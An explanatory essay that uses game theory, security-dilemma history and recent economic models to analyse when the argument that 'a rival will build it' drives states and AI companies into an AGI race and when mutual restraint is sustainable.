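# Why "a rival will build it" produces a race when every rival says it

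## What does "a rival will build it" claim, and what happens when every rival says it?

"A rival will build it" is an argument for developing a technology that its developers consider dangerous. People who make the argument believe a competitor will build the technology anyway, so holding back would change only who has it. Harry Truman accepted a form of the argument in 1950, when the United States set out to develop the hydrogen bomb, and AI companies had to address it in 2026 when they called for slowing down together.

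Much of the current debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches the most able people at every kind of mental work. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and OpenAI has cited competition from China in opposing some rules on the use of copyrighted material, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts the Trump administration among the critics of AI regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

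Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival will build the technology.
2. It is worse for us if only the rival has it than if we both do.
3. So we should build it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they first set out the case for it as four assumptions. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to dominate the world. The third is that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some other actor is already racing, or probably will. The first three concern the technology and its consequences, and they support the premise that it is worse if only the rival has AGI. Whether the fourth is true depends on what other people decide.

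The premise about being left behind can be false. If the technology is likely to escape control whoever builds it, a second project may add danger and protect nobody, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that human extinction might be much worse for a country than an adversary's dominance. But if a rival is certain to build the technology, and a party would rather both had it than the rival alone, that party does better by building. The problem arises when the rival makes the same argument.

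### Alder and Birch

Suppose only two companies, Alder and Birch, can build a certain machine. The directors of both think it might cause a disaster and would prefer that nobody build it. But they would rather own one than have their competitor be the only owner.

Alder's directors decide to build because they expect Birch to. They have no spy at Birch. They know only that Birch's directors are sensible people in the same position, who must be expecting Alder to build. Birch's directors, meeting the same week, decide to build by the same reasoning. Each board's premise is therefore the other's conclusion. In this example neither board has any other reason to build, such as profit or an old grudge.

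The same reasoning could also lead both companies to hold back. If Alder's directors expected Birch to hold back, they would too, and Birch's directors, expecting that, would have no reason to build. Since the same preferences support either outcome, this circle of expectations can explain why two companies keep racing once they have started, but it doesn't show that they had to start.

It also explains why "it will be built anyway" sounds convincing. Once Alder and Birch are both building the machine, either could stop and the other would still build it. Each board is therefore right as long as it treats the other company's conduct as fixed. But if both stopped, the machine would not be built, so "it will be built whatever the two of us do" is false. The word "anyway" obscures this difference because it leaves unclear whose conduct the speaker is holding fixed.

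With ten capable developers instead of two, nine could stop and "a rival will build it" would still be true for each of them if the tenth kept going. Restraint therefore works only if every developer who could build it stops.

### Conditional and independent reasons

Whether anyone can break the circle depends on why the rival is building. A reason to build is conditional if it would disappear if the rival stopped, and independent if it would remain. As described so far, Alder and Birch have only conditional reasons, so both would stop if each could be sure that the other had.

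The case is different if Birch's directors expect the machine to earn them a fortune and think the money outweighs the danger. They will then build regardless of what Alder does. Alder's premise that Birch will build is now true, where before it rested on a guess about Birch's guess. If Alder's directors still think it worse to be left behind, the argument is sound for them. No assurance from Alder would stop Birch. Somebody would have to change what Birch stands to gain, by payment, law or threat. Birch's directors may still say, correctly, that Alder will build, but they are building for the money.

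Real developers usually have reasons of both kinds, so the question is whether the independent reasons would be enough on their own. Seeing a rival hard at work does not answer it, because the rival may be working out of fear. Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, distinguishes the fact that many people are building AI very fast from the claim that doing so is in their selfish interest. Grace argues that people who confuse the two give up on coordination because they assume the other players are "immovably committed".

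Writers on AI disagree about whether states' reasons to race depend on what their rivals do. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they believed that others would. According to Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an analysis from the research group Convergence Analysis, advocates of racing more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, an American offer of restraint would be wasted. Mateusz found little support for the claim in early 2025. The Chinese Communist Party had not stated clear views on seeking a decisive advantage through AI, and an American crash programme might provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to answer.

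Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do against an opponent certain to race no matter what. They think no real opponent is like this, and that a country that refrains makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. They may well be right, but many advocates have exactly such an opponent in mind, and only evidence about the particular rival can settle the disagreement.

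### The four results

Game theorists would show the choice facing Alder and Birch as a table. Each company can race (develop as fast as possible) or restrain (hold back), so there are four possible results. The numbers below rank these results for each company. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder restrains** | Both restrain: Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder restrains alone: Alder 0, Birch 2 |
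| **Alder races** | Alder races alone: Alder 2, Birch 0 | Both race: Alder 1, Birch 1 |

A party's best reply is the choice that gives it the best result, given what the other party does. If Birch races, Alder's best reply is to race, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. If Birch restrains, Alder's best reply is to restrain, because it gets 3 by restraining and 2 by racing.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. This table has two equilibria. When both companies race, one that stops alone drops from 1 to 0, and when both restrain, one that starts racing alone drops from 3 to 2. Each company therefore does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make.

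If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because of the fortune to be made, racing becomes the best reply to restraint as well, by 4 to 3. Racing is then a dominant strategy for both companies, meaning that it is each one's best reply whatever the other does. Each company therefore has a sufficient independent reason to build. The only equilibrium left is the race, where each gets 1 although both could have had 3. The change turns the table from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put 4 on racing alone when they chart the view they oppose.

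"A rival will build it" applies equally to both versions. Someone who assumes that Birch will build is considering only the right-hand column of the table, and if they add that being left behind is worse, they are comparing the two cells in that column, 1 against 0. That comparison is the same in both versions. The versions differ only in the left-hand column, where Birch restrains, which is not part of the argument.

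One company with a dominant strategy is enough to cause a race. If Birch gets 4 for racing alone while Alder still gets 2, Birch races whatever Alder does. Alder's directors expect this, so they race as well, and both companies get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) treats this as a variant of the dilemma that works only if the players know enough about each other. Here, Alder's directors must know how Birch ranks the results and that Birch acts on the ranking.

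A fact is common knowledge among the players when they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

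If racing is the dominant strategy for both companies, common knowledge hardly matters, because each board need only look at its own payoffs. It matters a great deal when each board's reason to race depends on what it expects the other to do. Both boards may prefer mutual restraint, and each may even know that the other prefers it. Alder's directors can still race because they are unsure whether Birch's directors know that Alder prefers restraint, and Birch will build if it doubts this.

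### The result that goes missing

Scholars of war have long studied the same circle, which they call a security dilemma. What one side does for its own safety makes the other less safe and prompts it to respond. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), and Robert Jervis analysed it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), using two-by-two games like those above.

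A security dilemma can arise even when no one involved wishes anyone harm. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that large inevitably threatened any other state with a coast to raid, trade to intercept or colonies to cut off.

Jervis also found an official who worked through the payoff table decades before game theory existed. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on whether to extend a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Russia might build a line there too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage, leaving Britain much worse off. If both built, the advantages might cancel out, and Britain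 would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better or worse off than before. Nicholson concluded that, on balance, Britain would do better to build.

Nicholson left out the fourth case, in which neither country builds, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Nicholson's own reasoning implies that this case is better for Britain than both countries building. If two railways would leave Britain in the same position but with less money, then no railways would leave it in that position with the money unspent. It is less clear whether Britain would still have wanted a railway if Russia built none. Nicholson set a considerable advantage against a considerable cost but never compared that result with having no railways at all, so we cannot tell from the memorandum whether Britain's reason to build depended on Russia building.

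### Aschenbrenner's argument of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Mateusz counts it as one of the two documents that did most to spread the case for an American race to powerful AI. Aschenbrenner states the premise about being left behind in the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*: "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." He concludes that America must lead and cannot simply "pause".

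That chapter opens with James Chadwick, the physicist who wrote the 1941 British report on the atomic bomb, recalling his realisation that the bomb was inevitable because "some country" would act on ideas that everybody would soon have. Nobody can negotiate with an unnamed rival like Chadwick's, but Aschenbrenner's rival is a specific country with a government to negotiate with.

The premise that this rival will build comes in an earlier chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, where Aschenbrenner advises planning for an all-out Chinese effort. He placed American companies well ahead at the time, and expected the Chinese government to "wake up" as it watched AI capabilities leap, revenues explode and trillion-dollar computing clusters go up. Much of that progress would be American, so in his own account American building helps bring about the Chinese effort that justifies it. This circularity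 does not refute him, since a government that has started building may find its own reasons to continue.

His programme leaves out joint restraint before either side has won. He briefly considers it and calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any two governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more could not have overwhelmed the other. With AI, a side that cheated by secretly starting a crash programme might gain a decisive lead within months.

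Aschenbrenner instead proposes a healthy American lead, of about two years if possible. He thinks a close race is the most dangerous situation, and he wants the lead partly so that America can slow down at a critical point, for six months, say. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks those who would race what they plan to do after winning, when other countries know that AGI is possible and hurry to copy it. Aschenbrenner's answer is that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits in exchange for non-proliferation and safety rules. He thinks China would accept because it would have no other choice. He thinks the same bargain would fail if offered earlier, because cheating would be too quick and too rewarding. That argument depends on how fast a cheat could pull ahead and how soon the other side would find out.

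## Is the resulting race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Aschenbrenner rejected an early treaty because he expected countries to gain by cheating. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if they would, and an assurance game if a country that cheated would end up worse off than one that kept its word.

In a prisoner's dilemma the order of the four results, from best to worst, is: race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone. In an assurance game the first two change places. (Racing alone may even drop to third without changing the game.)

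Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how racing alone compares with mutual restraint, though people who oppose racing often focus on how terrible the race itself would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table, which they revise in stages, shows the difference. They start from the view they oppose, which gives a country 4 for racing alone, 3 if both restrain, 2 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. After arguing that a race would make catastrophe much more likely, they lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but with a worse outcome if both race. They then question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint.

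Racing and restraint are now equally good against a restrained rival, so racing is no longer strictly better in every case. But it is never worse, and against a racing rival it is still worth 1, while restraint is worth 0. A country with the slightest doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore race. An assurance game requires racing alone to be worth less than 3, the value of mutual restraint.

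### RAND's model

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives both games from one set of assumptions. Two countries simultaneously choose either a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, its benefit from adopting the technology later.

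If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

"Restrain" in this model means developing at the normal pace. Somebody builds AGI in all four cases, so the best result is a safer AGI.

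Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries show restraint, each has an even chance of 100 or 20 and expects 60. A country that races alone has a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 20, so it expects 76 minus c. Its restrained rival has the reverse chances and expects 44 minus c. If both race, the chances are even again and each expects 60 minus c.

| Result for one country | Small danger (c = 10) | Large danger (c = 30) |
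|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both restrain | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |
| Restrain alone | 34 | 14 |

With the small danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing has a higher payoff than restraint whether the rival restrains itself (66 to 60) or races (50 to 34). With the large danger, it is an assurance game in which restraint is the better reply to restraint (60 to 46) and racing is the better reply to racing (30 to 14).

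The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16 and an assurance game if c is above 16, because a country gains 16 by racing. Racing raises its chance of coming first by 0.2, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second. In symbols, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Racing against a restrained rival also creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, which lowers the country's payoff by c, so the country does better by racing only if the gain exceeds c.

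If its rival is already racing, a country still gains 16 by racing and adds no danger, because the rival has already created all of it. Racing would therefore remain the best reply to racing even if c were 1,000. A larger danger makes an agreement more attractive, but it gives a country no reason to hold back once its rival has started.

Under the formula, a better payoff for coming second could also turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the country that comes second could count on 60 instead of 20, racing would gain a country only 8, and even the small danger of 10 would be enough to create an assurance game. Aschenbrenner wants America to offer China a share of the benefits once victory is certain. A believable offer made beforehand by both sides would also reduce the temptation to race.

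### Building or not building

A different calculation is needed if the countries can leave the technology unbuilt. Let W be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, D the size of the loss from a catastrophe, and p the probability that whoever builds the system causes one. If nobody builds, nothing changes, and each country scores 0. A country that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. It does better to restrain when that figure is negative, which happens when

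p > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good, restraint becomes an equilibrium once the probability of catastrophe passes 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, and to 1% if it would be ninety-nine times as bad. People who expect victory to settle the whole future in their favour may consider it nearly as good as a catastrophe would be bad, so their threshold stays close to 50%.

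The formula leaves out the harm a country would suffer if its rival won, although this harm is the main reason people give for racing. It does so because the threshold applies when the rival restrains itself, and a rival that does so cannot win. The harm does matter if the rival builds. Building then gives a country an even chance of winning instead of none, without changing the probability of catastrophe, provided that only the first system counts. So the belief that defeat by China would be intolerable is a reason to race if China races, but not a reason to reject an agreement that China would keep.

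At very low risk, the game may be neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Suppose victory is worth 100, defeat −40 and a catastrophe −900. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, each country expects about 21 when both race and 0 when neither does. Both would rather race each other than restrain together, so there is no cooperation problem to solve. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. Each country's preferences, from best to worst, are to race alone, for both to race, for both to restrain, and to restrain alone. On these numbers, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk passes about 3%, and an assurance game when it passes 10%.

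A game can also be Deadlock at each step and a dilemma overall. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 2.4 in a round for being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Two unsafe players therefore do better in every round than two safe ones. But unsafe play increases the risk of losing at the end. Once that risk can reach about 13%, two players who are safe throughout do better in total, although unsafe play still earns more in each round.

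### Would states prefer that nobody raced?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the two main assumptions of advocates of racing. One is that artificial superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with their own survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, winning would be far less attractive than it sounds.

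A system able to overwhelm every other military would threaten nuclear-armed states' ability to retaliate, so those states would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country could avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. The country might keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely for something so large. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves, which implies that the race is too close for anyone to have time for caution.

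If the project survived, its makers might lose control of the system they had built. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also destroy the state that built it, and a decisive lead would come from a sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so the United States might beat China but lose its democracy.

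Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. The wide gap between 10 and 2 reflects their view of the dangers, but they say the argument would hold with a much narrower gap.

The paper overstates its case in saying that a "non-negligible probability" of these dangers is enough to make both states prefer that nobody build. A 5% chance of catastrophe is far from negligible, but if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a state's expected outcome is still better if it races alone than if nobody builds. The three dangers are reasons to think the risk may be high enough to reverse that preference, but they still have to be weighed against the value of winning.

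Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be. Each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. A pausing state removes that risk but falls behind in speed. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. For evenly matched states, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology, their formulas give two thresholds:

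- Once C exceeds about 1.6, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses.
- Once C exceeds about 8.9, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

Between the two lies an assurance game. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause without needing any assurance.

The lower threshold is far below the one in the build-or-not calculation above, which, at the same 15% risk, requires a catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. The thresholds differ because in Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that pause still end up with a winner, who gets superintelligence safely. Each state gives up little by pausing because it keeps an even chance of the whole prize. The model's "moratorium" is a delay that completely solves the safety problem. If a real pause left the problem half solved, or never ended, states would have to fear catastrophe more than the model implies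 before they agreed to one.

The model by Roussel and colleagues also shows that states facing the same danger may still have different interests. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and C is 2. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard does best to race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. They call this situation "Subversion".

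They cite growing concern among researchers, the public and governments since 2023 as evidence that states are moving towards the thresholds. But a government can set up a safety institute and still value victory more than it fears disaster. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven accepts this in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same model, where it says investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

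### Companies that can change speed

Real developers can revise their choices as the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment and can see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. The companies can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, keeping the most advanced technology level with safety research.

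At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The short period of safety is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up.

Suppose a company's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, and that doing safety research slows its progress to a fraction g of full speed. The lower cutoff is then (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α, where 1 − g is the extra speed from racing. The lower cutoff uses α − β because, when both companies speed up, each loses part of its gain to the other's progress. The upper cutoff uses the full α because a company that takes its rival's speed as given counts only the effect of its own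 progress. Between the cutoffs, racing leaves the two companies worse off overall, but each still does better by racing against a rival that never slows.

A leader sometimes gains little by racing instead of slowing down alone. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, in which a small leader slows until its racing rival catches up and then races again. Relative to its initial profits, the leader gets 0.3396 this way and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so slowing down alone lowers its payoff by about 1.5%.

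In the low-risk case, the companies' game is closer to Deadlock than to the prisoner's dilemma it resembles, because both make more money by racing than by pacing. The model has no ordinary prisoner's dilemma partly because neither company can pull ahead without the other noticing. When Fudenberg and Koh let the companies hide their progress for a time, the temptation to cheat returns. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops can never restart. There too, when disaster is likely enough relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the companies cannot observe each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

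Other economists find that danger does little to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the first player to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole market and a failure ruins everyone. Greater ruin widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI even though society would be better off if they did not. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that, in a large enough market, companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

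In RAND's model too, greater danger does nothing to deter a country that expects its rival to race, so these findings conflict less than they seem to with the idea that greater danger favours restraint.

### Governments that want to be ahead

All these models assume that each side cares about its own payoff, but a government might care more about being ahead. In RAND's example, the danger harms both countries equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between their payoffs. A government that looks only at that difference is 32 ahead if it races alone, 32 behind if it restrains alone, and level if both race or both restrain. Racing is therefore its dominant strategy, however large the danger. But the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because such a government values mutual restraint and a mutual race equally.

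Few governments are so single-minded, but a milder concern for rank can be enough to turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the danger is the large one, 30, and a government counts each point of lead over its rival as half a point for itself. Racing alone is then worth 46 plus half of the 32-point lead, or 62, which is more than the 60 from mutual restraint.

A state can fear domination without wanting to dominate. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control of superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the technology. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. It therefore builds. But if it were sure that China would hold back, building would add a 10% chance of disaster without protecting it from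 anything. A state that cares only about survival is therefore still in an assurance game, even if it regards foreign rule as no better than extinction. The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* fails for a state that wants to rule others and will accept some risk of extinction to do so.

A country's leaders may also have different goals from its citizens. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a danger threatens the citizens, but the person who would hold the power may see it as part of the prize. Suppose that, with c at 30, a leader values coming first at 180 instead of 100. Racing alone is then worth 102 to the leader and mutual restraint 100, so the leader is in a prisoner's dilemma while the citizens are in an assurance game. An ageing leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing in time has a similar private reason to hurry. Roussel and colleagues add that a party fighting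 for re-election may choose policies against the nation's long-term interest.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. A danger that would make citizens demand restraint may therefore look small to shareholders, who can lose no more than they own.

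### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way. Suppose instead that one puts the danger at 10 and the other at 30, and each knows the other's view. They have the same technology, values and prizes. The optimistic country races because, at a danger of 10, racing is better whatever its rival does. The worried country would have kept an agreement, but it expects its rival to race, and it expects a payoff of 30 from racing and 14 from restraining alone. It therefore races too, even though it believes it will lose half the value it could have had.

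Evidence might help where a promise would not, because if the optimists came to believe that the danger was above 16, they too would prefer mutual restraint. A country that is sure of the danger therefore has a selfish reason to share its safety findings with its rival, as long as they don't also help the rival build faster. But the worried country could be the one that is wrong, in which case good evidence would turn what it thought was an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

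### When a second racer adds to the danger

In RAND's model, racing is the best response to a rival who races because the model assumes that a second racer does not add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this as an assumption that later work might change. It is doubtful, because two hurried projects give two chances of an accident, and a leader with a rival close behind has more reason to skip tests.

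Without the assumption, a country has to ask how much danger its own racing would add. In the running example, racing always gains it 16, so it should race if it would add less than 16 and restrain if it would add more. The answer may depend on what the rival is doing, which gives four possible games:

| | Adds less than 16 if the rival races | Adds more than 16 if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
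| **Adds less than 16 if the rival restrains** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Adds more than 16 if the rival restrains** | Assurance game | Harmony |

Suppose one racer creates a danger of 10 and two create a danger of 30. For each country, racing alone is then worth 66, mutual restraint 60, restraining alone 34 and a mutual race 30. A mutual race is now the worst result for each country. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each country would most like to race alone, but it does better to hold back if it is certain the other will race. The equilibria are the two results in which one country races and the other holds back.

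Now suppose one racer creates a danger of 30 and two create a danger of 60. Each country gets 60 if both hold back, 46 if it races alone, 14 if only the other races, and 0 if both race. Restraint is dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the other country does, so neither country needs a treaty or any trust in the other to hold back. This game is called Harmony.

In both games, "a rival will build it" is a reason to hold back. In the Harmony example, a country that restrains alone gets 14, whereas racing would have left it with nothing. Its people may well feel cheated, because it could have had 60.

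A smaller change to the model can have the same effect. Abraham and colleagues impose the loss c whenever anyone accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first. If the danger instead arises only when a hurried country wins, a country that holds back against a racing rival keeps a 30% chance of finishing first and averting the danger. With the same A, B and x, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma when c is below about 23, an assurance game between 23 and 53, and Harmony above 53. The second threshold of Roussel and colleagues, at 8.9, arises for the same reason, since the danger in their model also depends on how carefully the winner worked.

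Abraham and colleagues also mention that rushing could cause accidents, which might turn the public against AI and slow down the country that rushed. If rushing made a country less likely to finish first, racing would bring it no benefit to offset the danger.

How much danger a second racer adds depends on the technology. If one careless project is enough to ruin everyone, and a careful rival could not prevent it, the second racer adds little danger and the case for keeping up is strong. The case is much weaker if a careful project might finish first, or if rivalry itself makes the leader careless.

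### Rivals who reason alike

So far, each country has treated its rival's choice as separate from its own. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought this was a mistake when the players are equally rational. In RAND's example with a danger of 10, racing is dominant. But if both governments reason in exactly the same way, they will reach the same decision, so either both restrain and get 60 or both race and get 50. Hofstadter would say that each government should see this and restrain.

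Hofstadter wrote to friends and colleagues, asking them to play a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If everyone defected, each would get $19, while someone who cooperated along with ten others would get $30. Yet defecting paid more for any one player, whatever the others did. He argued that the players had to reason their way to an answer and had no real choice about it. If reasoning led him to cooperate, it would lead every other rational player to cooperate too. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he says this requires no "mystical kind of causality", only that reasoning works the same way for everyone. Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, lamented that the United States and the Soviet Union had not recognised the symmetry between them.

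His friends and colleagues were mostly unconvinced. Some twenty years later, a contributor to the extropy-chat mailing list argued in *Superrationality* that this failure, and the idea's absence from experts' work on game theory, were reasons to doubt it. Unpopularity is weak evidence against an argument, but the usual objection is stronger. Even if two governments think alike, neither's choice affects the other's. If the rival has chosen restraint, racing yields 66 instead of 60, and if the rival has chosen to race, racing yields 50 instead of 34.

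Even if Hofstadter is right on this point, his argument supports restraint only when the two governments are very alike. Suppose a government treats its own choice as evidence of what its rival will choose, and let q be the probability that the two choices match. Restraint is then worth 60q + 34(1 − q), and racing is worth 50q + 66(1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above about 76%. Rival governments have different leaders, different information and different estimates of what victory is worth. If one puts the danger at 30 and the other puts it at 10, the first may choose restraint and the second may race without either making an error in reasoning.

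## How can rivals who all prefer restraint still end up racing?

Suppose both governments in RAND's example put the danger at 30. Each then gets 60 if both hold back, 46 if it races alone, 30 if both race and 14 if it holds back alone. Both prefer mutual restraint to any other result. But each has to choose before it knows what the other will do, and a government will race if it thinks its rival is likely enough to.

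### How much trust restraint requires

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 60p + 14(1 − p), and racing is worth 46p + 30(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 16/30, or about 53%. This is the assurance threshold, the lowest probability at which restraint is a government's best choice. A government that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to restrain will therefore race, even though it would much prefer that neither side did.

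A shorter calculation gives the same number. Racing always gains a country 16 in this example, but it adds the danger c only if the rival restrains. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, the expected harm from racing is pc, and a country does better to restrain when p is above 16/c. That threshold is 80% if the danger is 20, 27% if it is 60, and 16% if it is 100. A larger danger cannot deter a country that is certain its rival is racing, but it greatly reduces how much trust an unsure country needs in order to restrain.

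With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is only 11%, so a state would race only if it thought its rival more than eight times as likely to race as to restrain itself. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the game would still be an assurance game, but the threshold would be 50%, and moderate doubt would be enough to start a race.

The more rivals there are, the more a government must trust each one before it chooses restraint. Suppose there are four, each deciding independently, and one racer does as much harm as four. With the same payoffs, restraint is the government's better choice only if there is at least a 53% chance that all four restrain. The government must then be about 85% sure of each rival, since 0.85 is roughly the fourth root of 0.53. With nine rivals, it must be about 93% sure of each. If it is only 80% sure of each of four rivals, the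 chance that all of them restrain is 41%. But if the rivals' choices are linked so that all four would do the same thing, for instance because they would follow the same leader, a 53% chance is enough again.

### Fear of the other's fear

If both governments prefer mutual restraint, the source of so much doubt is not obvious. Jervis thought arms spirals happen partly because leaders fail to understand them. The economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational players who understood their situation perfectly could still fall into such a spiral.

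Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar simply left. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. The householder may expect this and shoot before the burglar does. Each could end up shooting in self-defence because he fears the other will do the same.

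In Schelling's first attempt to model this, the risk of attack either stayed where it started or jumped to certainty, which was not the effect he was looking for. Each player gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for attacking alone, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for being the only one not to, so the assurance threshold is 50%. He then assumed that each player has some fixed chance of attacking irrationally, and that both players know both chances. If each chance is 20%, each player can be 80% sure of the other's restraint, well above the threshold. Neither has a reason to attack first, and both can see this, so the fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the original 20%. If either player's chance of an irrational attack is above 50%, the other attacks in self-defence and both end up attacking.

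Fear did build on itself when Schelling assumed that the burglar and the householder react nervously instead of calculating. If each one's nervousness makes the other more nervous, the chance that one of them shoots keeps rising. This plausibly describes two frightened people, but it leaves open whether fear could build the same way between rational governments.

### How racing spreads from a few governments to all

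Two rivals who both prefer restraint can still end up racing if neither knows how willing the other is to race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race by acquiring a new weapon or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A government that holds back while its rival races loses d. A government that races pays a cost c, and gains a small amount μ if it races alone.

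Each government knows how great a burden building the weapon would be for itself, but not for its rival. The burden is only partly financial. One leader may have moral objections, another may enjoy the prestige of owning the weapon, and a third may have found a cheap supply of fissile material. Each government does know how likely its rival's burden is to be of any given size.

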